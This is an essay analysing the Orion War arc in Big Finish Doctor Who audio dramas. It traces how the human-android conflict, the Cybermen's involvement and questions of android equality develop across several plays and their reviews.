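Big Finish returned to the war in 2005 with *Cyberman*, a four-part series that Briggs wrote and directed. The Doctor isn't in it, so nobody is there to talk either side out of using the Cybermen. Big Finish dates the first part to September 2005 and the last to December, but *Telos*, a fan-written synopsis on Doctor Who Guide, dates the last to February 2006.

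### Project Scorpius

The war is about twenty years old by this point, and the humans are losing. Admiral Karen Brett becomes their hero after torturing Helliton, an android sympathiser in her own forces, to death. According to Doctor Who Guide, Helliton had falsified intelligence reports and sent thousands of soldiers into an ambush. Brett suspects that an android fleet is hiding nearby, waiting for her to attempt a rescue. While the trapped soldiers go on dying, she tortures Helliton until he gives her the frequency that will reveal the fleet, and then she destroys it. The battle kills 50,000 humans.

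Helliton goes much further than Charley, who wouldn't take sides. Brett tells him that he is entitled to think androids deserve to live, but that he swore loyalty to comrades who died because they trusted him. She is right about the betrayal, but she treats the question behind the war as a matter of private opinion. It can't be one, because if Helliton is right, Brett has just killed a fleet full of people.

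The androids then start killing civilians as well as soldiers, which is even harder to defend. They attack the undefended Vaslovian system, where millions die, including Brett's parents. They give the Vaslovians no choice, though in Ike's history they had at least offered one to the humans of Orion. Androids who took no part in the attack still have their claim to equality, but Brett now has a much better reason than Ike's to hate the other side. Protesters have been urging her to negotiate, but she turns to Project Scorpius instead.

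The Earth authorities set up Scorpius after Operation Sword of Orion failed, and named it after the scorpion that killed Orion in Greek myth. The project's staff find a crashed Cybermen ship off the Isle of Wight with a working Cyber-Planner, the intelligence that directs the Cybermen, which soon takes over the project. The Planner has the project's leader, Paul Hunt, half converted, so he serves the Cybermen but still passes for human. The Cybermen kill the president, who had tried to shut Scorpius down, and the Senate appoints Brett in his place. Hunt offers her an army and an end to her grief, and she gives in.

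According to Doctor Who Guide's *Conversion*, Hunt proposes to start with the traitors and political dissidents in a penal colony. Soon the Cybermen are also taking refugees from the war zones, drugging them to keep them docile and shipping them away for Cyber-conversion. Brett tells the public that the new troops are volunteers. By then Hunt is erasing her doubts, so she isn't fully to blame, but she had already accepted that some humans could be used up to win the war. The authorities, who had denied from the start that androids were people, were now treating their own refugees as material.

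All this seems to support the Doctor's warning to Deeva that the Cybermen would destroy whoever used them. But the Cyber-Planner took over before the Earth authorities could convert anyone themselves, so Scorpius doesn't show whether an army could control Cybermen it had made.

The best argument for the androids in this series comes from Liam Barnaby, who hates them. He is Brett's old friend and military commander, and Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Cyberman* calls him "a carbon bigot". After Hunt has him dismissed and tries to kill him, an android spy, Samantha Thorn, saves his life, and he is disgusted to learn what she is. Later, aboard an android warship, he notices that its commander, Riordan, is jealous of him over Samantha. He provokes Riordan into hitting him and doesn't hit back, because he wants to talk about it.

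Deeva had asked what the difference was if nobody could tell. Barnaby can tell, but he accepts Riordan as an equal because he recognises his jealousy. Someone like Ike could answer that an android can copy jealousy as easily as a face. But Riordan is commanding a dangerous mission and has good reason to hide his jealousy, so it is hard to see why he would fake it. Barnaby doubts that one man changing his mind will make much difference. He also changed his own mind only after his government had turned on him, which few humans will have experienced.

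### Sara and the War Council

The war returned in September 2008 in two plays about the android agents Sara and Temeter. In *Kingdom of Silver* (Swallow, 2008), they go to Tasak, a planet just out of a civil war, whose rulers have been digging up ancient machinery without knowing that it belongs to the Cybermen. The agents know, but keep quiet because their mission is to find such machinery. The seventh Doctor, McGann's predecessor, replies "How very human of you" when the agents tell him that both armies are now searching the galaxy for Cybermen relics.

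Temeter has his own prejudices. He calls humans "organics" and says they make the same mistakes wherever they are. Sara asks him how androids are any different, and whether they weren't supposed to be better. Deeva excused a plan to use human prisoners by saying that androids learn from their creators. Sara sees the same resemblance but is ashamed of it, which is the fairer response because her people rebelled against how those creators behaved.

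Events on Tasak make the Doctor's warning about the Cybermen look too simple. The planet's rulers have used the Cybermen's machinery to make medicines and end their war. One of the drugs contains microscopic machines that turn a scientist into something close to a Cyberman, but only after the Cybermen wake and send a signal. The Doctor first insists that nobody can domesticate this technology, but later says that only how people use it is good or evil. His second view fits what happened better, because the disaster on Tasak, as on Earth, came from Cybermen who were still functioning.

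Riga, the ruler of the city, dies because he won't abandon a friend who betrayed him. The Doctor tells the agents that perhaps they can learn something from organics. Temeter hardly needs to learn this. On a later mission he lets a saboteur escape because he won't leave Sara to die, and in the companion play, *Keepsake*, the androids' War Council has them both examined for it. The examiners also blame them for destroying the base on Tasak. When Sara says that billions of innocent lives were at stake, one examiner corrects this to "billions of human lives."

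The examiners read the agents' memories without permission. When Temeter objects that this violates "personal boundaries", they tell him he may file a complaint afterwards. They call the couple's feelings "emotional emulations", which implies that androids only imitate emotion, and Ike would have agreed. When Temeter won't say whether his love for Sara let the saboteur escape, they switch off his emotions and he says it did. They then order that love removed from his mind. Sara's body goes to another agent, and what remains of her mind goes into a service droid.

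Nearly two thousand years later, the Doctor finds the droid lifting crates on a salvage platform. Its owner thinks it is about as clever as a dog. The droid greets the Doctor by name and plays back scraps of Sara's and Temeter's voices. The owner suggests that deleting the recordings would be kinder, in case some part of Sara is still in there and suffering, but the Doctor thinks any hope is better than none. His answer is comforting, but he doesn't know whether she can hope, and he leaves her working there.

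Sara's punishment closely resembles Cyber-conversion, since it takes away her feelings and most of her will and puts what is left to use. It is also worse than anything Ike described humans doing to androids. The androids' claim to equality still holds, because Sara is an android too and has as much right to it as the council. But the council seems to have wanted equality with humans more than it wanted rights for androids. The DiscContinuity Guide's review of *Kingdom of Silver* says *Keepsake* overshadows the longer play, and it certainly matters more to the rights dispute.

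### How the war ends

The second *Cyberman* series came out in December 2009. In *The Complete Cyberman*, Swallow says he wrote it because Briggs couldn't find the time. Brett is dead, Hunt governs an occupied Earth, and the Cybermen kidnap people for conversion and blame the disappearances on android attacks. After months adrift in a damaged ship, Samantha and Barnaby get back to human space and find that a resistance has formed.

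The android council has meanwhile decided to aim a doomsday weapon at Earth. CultBox's *‘Doctor Who’ audio spin-off review* explains that the council wants to deprive the Cybermen of their raw materials, which means killing everyone they might convert. The council has reason to fear that an Earth full of new Cybermen could wipe out the androids. But it has also started to see humans as the Cybermen do, as a stock of parts. Samantha goes to Earth to make the weapon unnecessary.

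According to Tardis Wiki, the resistance gets Samantha into the Cybermen's base, where she connects her mind to the Cyber-Planner and tries to disable it. She isn't strong enough, so she argues instead that the resistance will grow into a full war on Earth, which the Cybermen are in no position to win. The Planner accepts this and orders its forces off the planet. Before the strain of the connection kills her, Samantha gives Barnaby the code that will switch off the androids' weapon. The androids accept the code, and android ships attack the departing Cybermen. Hazel Trahn, a taxi driver in the resistance, says that "peace broke out".

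The Planner leaves because it expects to lose. Samantha doesn't appeal to justice, and it wouldn't have listened if she had. The androids' decision is more encouraging, because after the Cybermen left, the androids could still have used the weapon on the humans they had fought for over twenty years. But the two sides are known to have agreed only to stop the killing. The humans whom the androids expelled from Orion don't get their homes back, and the Earth authorities don't repeal the law against androids that the Doctor half remembered. Barnaby and the resistance know what they owe Samantha, but billions of other people know mainly that the androids nearly destroyed the planet.

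The best clue to what happened after the war is in an older book, Gary Russell's 1997 novel *Deadfall*. According to Tardis Wiki, a news service in the novel reports in 2594 that some military crews are nervous about serving under android captains because of the Orion War. If the wiki has the reference right, the war was in print four years before the 2001 play. Russell had worked on the Audio Visuals and probably took the war from the fan cassette. He can't have had the peace of 2009 in mind, but the novel fits it well. Within about eighty years of the war, androids command human crews, which Ike would have found unthinkable.

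By the time the Doctor finds Sara's droid, that prejudice seems to have gone too. The owner of the salvage platform asks who can tell organic from synthetic these days, and what the point of going to war over it was. He says this while ordering around a crew of robots, one of which used to be an android.

### Deeva's return

Briggs wrote and Ken Bentley directed *Heart of Orion*, released in January 2022 as the last story in the box set *Charlotte Pollard: The Further Adventuress*. It takes place early in Charley's travels, while the war continues. Michelle Livingstone plays Deeva again. According to Tardis Wiki's *Heart of Orion*, the Doctor recognises a phrase Deeva had used to him, "what's the difference". He follows a distress signal back to Garazone.

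People there have been vanishing and returning with no memory of where they were, and they don't seem quite themselves. A police officer, Dakota Bly, keeps investigating after the witnesses withdraw their statements, because her daughter Selka is one of the people who came back. According to the blog review *Heart of Orion* (2022), those who returned are android duplicates controlled by a signal, and Deeva is in charge of them. Deeva has survived the cold and being pulled apart. Her mission is to stop the approaching Seventh Fleet by replacing its crew with androids.

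Deeva has called the Doctor because she wants a way out and thinks he could help others understand the androids' cause. The people she replaced are alive in gas tanks, although everyone assumes she has killed them. When Bly wants to destroy the fleet, Deeva tells her that Selka is among the people in the tanks. She also asks to die, because the signal that activates the duplicates works through her.

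This is better evidence of Deeva's character than her sacrifice in the first play, because it takes longer and she has more to lose. She has also apparently kept her promise about Cyber-conversion, since neither the method nor the Cybermen appear. But she has spent her second life on a plan that isn't much better. Ida Wood, in The Doctor Who Companion's *The Thrill of Going On Further Adventure(s)s with the Eighth Doctor*, notices that the plan uses devices from Cybermen stories and wonders whether the Cybermen were in an earlier draft. Even if that explains the resemblance, it works well, because it shows that the androids no longer need the Cybermen to teach them how to steal people and send back something obedient.

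Ike said there were no androids outside Orion, but they now live in human homes in Garazone, though only as impostors. This is bad for any android who would like to live there openly. In the first play, the fear of hidden androids was based on one spy. Now a human who suspects a neighbour or a daughter of being an android may well be right, and people with such suspicions are unlikely to vote for equal rights.

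Bly's search for Selka also shows something missing from Deeva's old question, which is that two people can be equals without either being a replacement for the other. A perfect duplicate might have the same feelings as Selka and deserve the same rights, and Bly would still want her daughter back. She would feel the same about a human twin, so this isn't bigotry. The same goes for Charley. The Doctor believes for a while that she is a duplicate, but she turns out to be the real one, and nobody ever activated her copy. A listener can be relieved at this without thinking less of androids.

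Reviewers mostly liked the play, though a nostalgic box set was likely to attract people who already loved the characters. Wood thought the script far stronger than that of *Sword of Orion*, apart from some "skulking around airships". Doctor Who Reviews complained of long, blunt explanations but praised Briggs for leaving out the Cybermen and concentrating on humans and androids. Its reviewer considered the androids alive in every respect, despite their programming. That is easier to accept of Deeva, who defies her mission, than of duplicates who obey a signal. The blog reviewer gave the play eight out of ten but found Deeva's return "beyond obvious". Two listeners on TARDIS Guide thought the play was the best story in the set.

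The ending got the most praise. Tony Fyler, in *Doctor Who: Charlotte Pollard*, called it "very neatly plotted" and admired its philosophical weight, and Wood thought it was possibly the strongest part. The Seventh Fleet celebrates a cull of androids, and some of those celebrating are androids themselves and don't know it. They presumably have the rank and respect that androids once demanded, and would lose both if a wound exposed their nerves. Ike would have to admit that they do the job as well as anyone. But the androids who wrote those reports on maltreatment wanted humans to treat them as equals while knowing they were androids.
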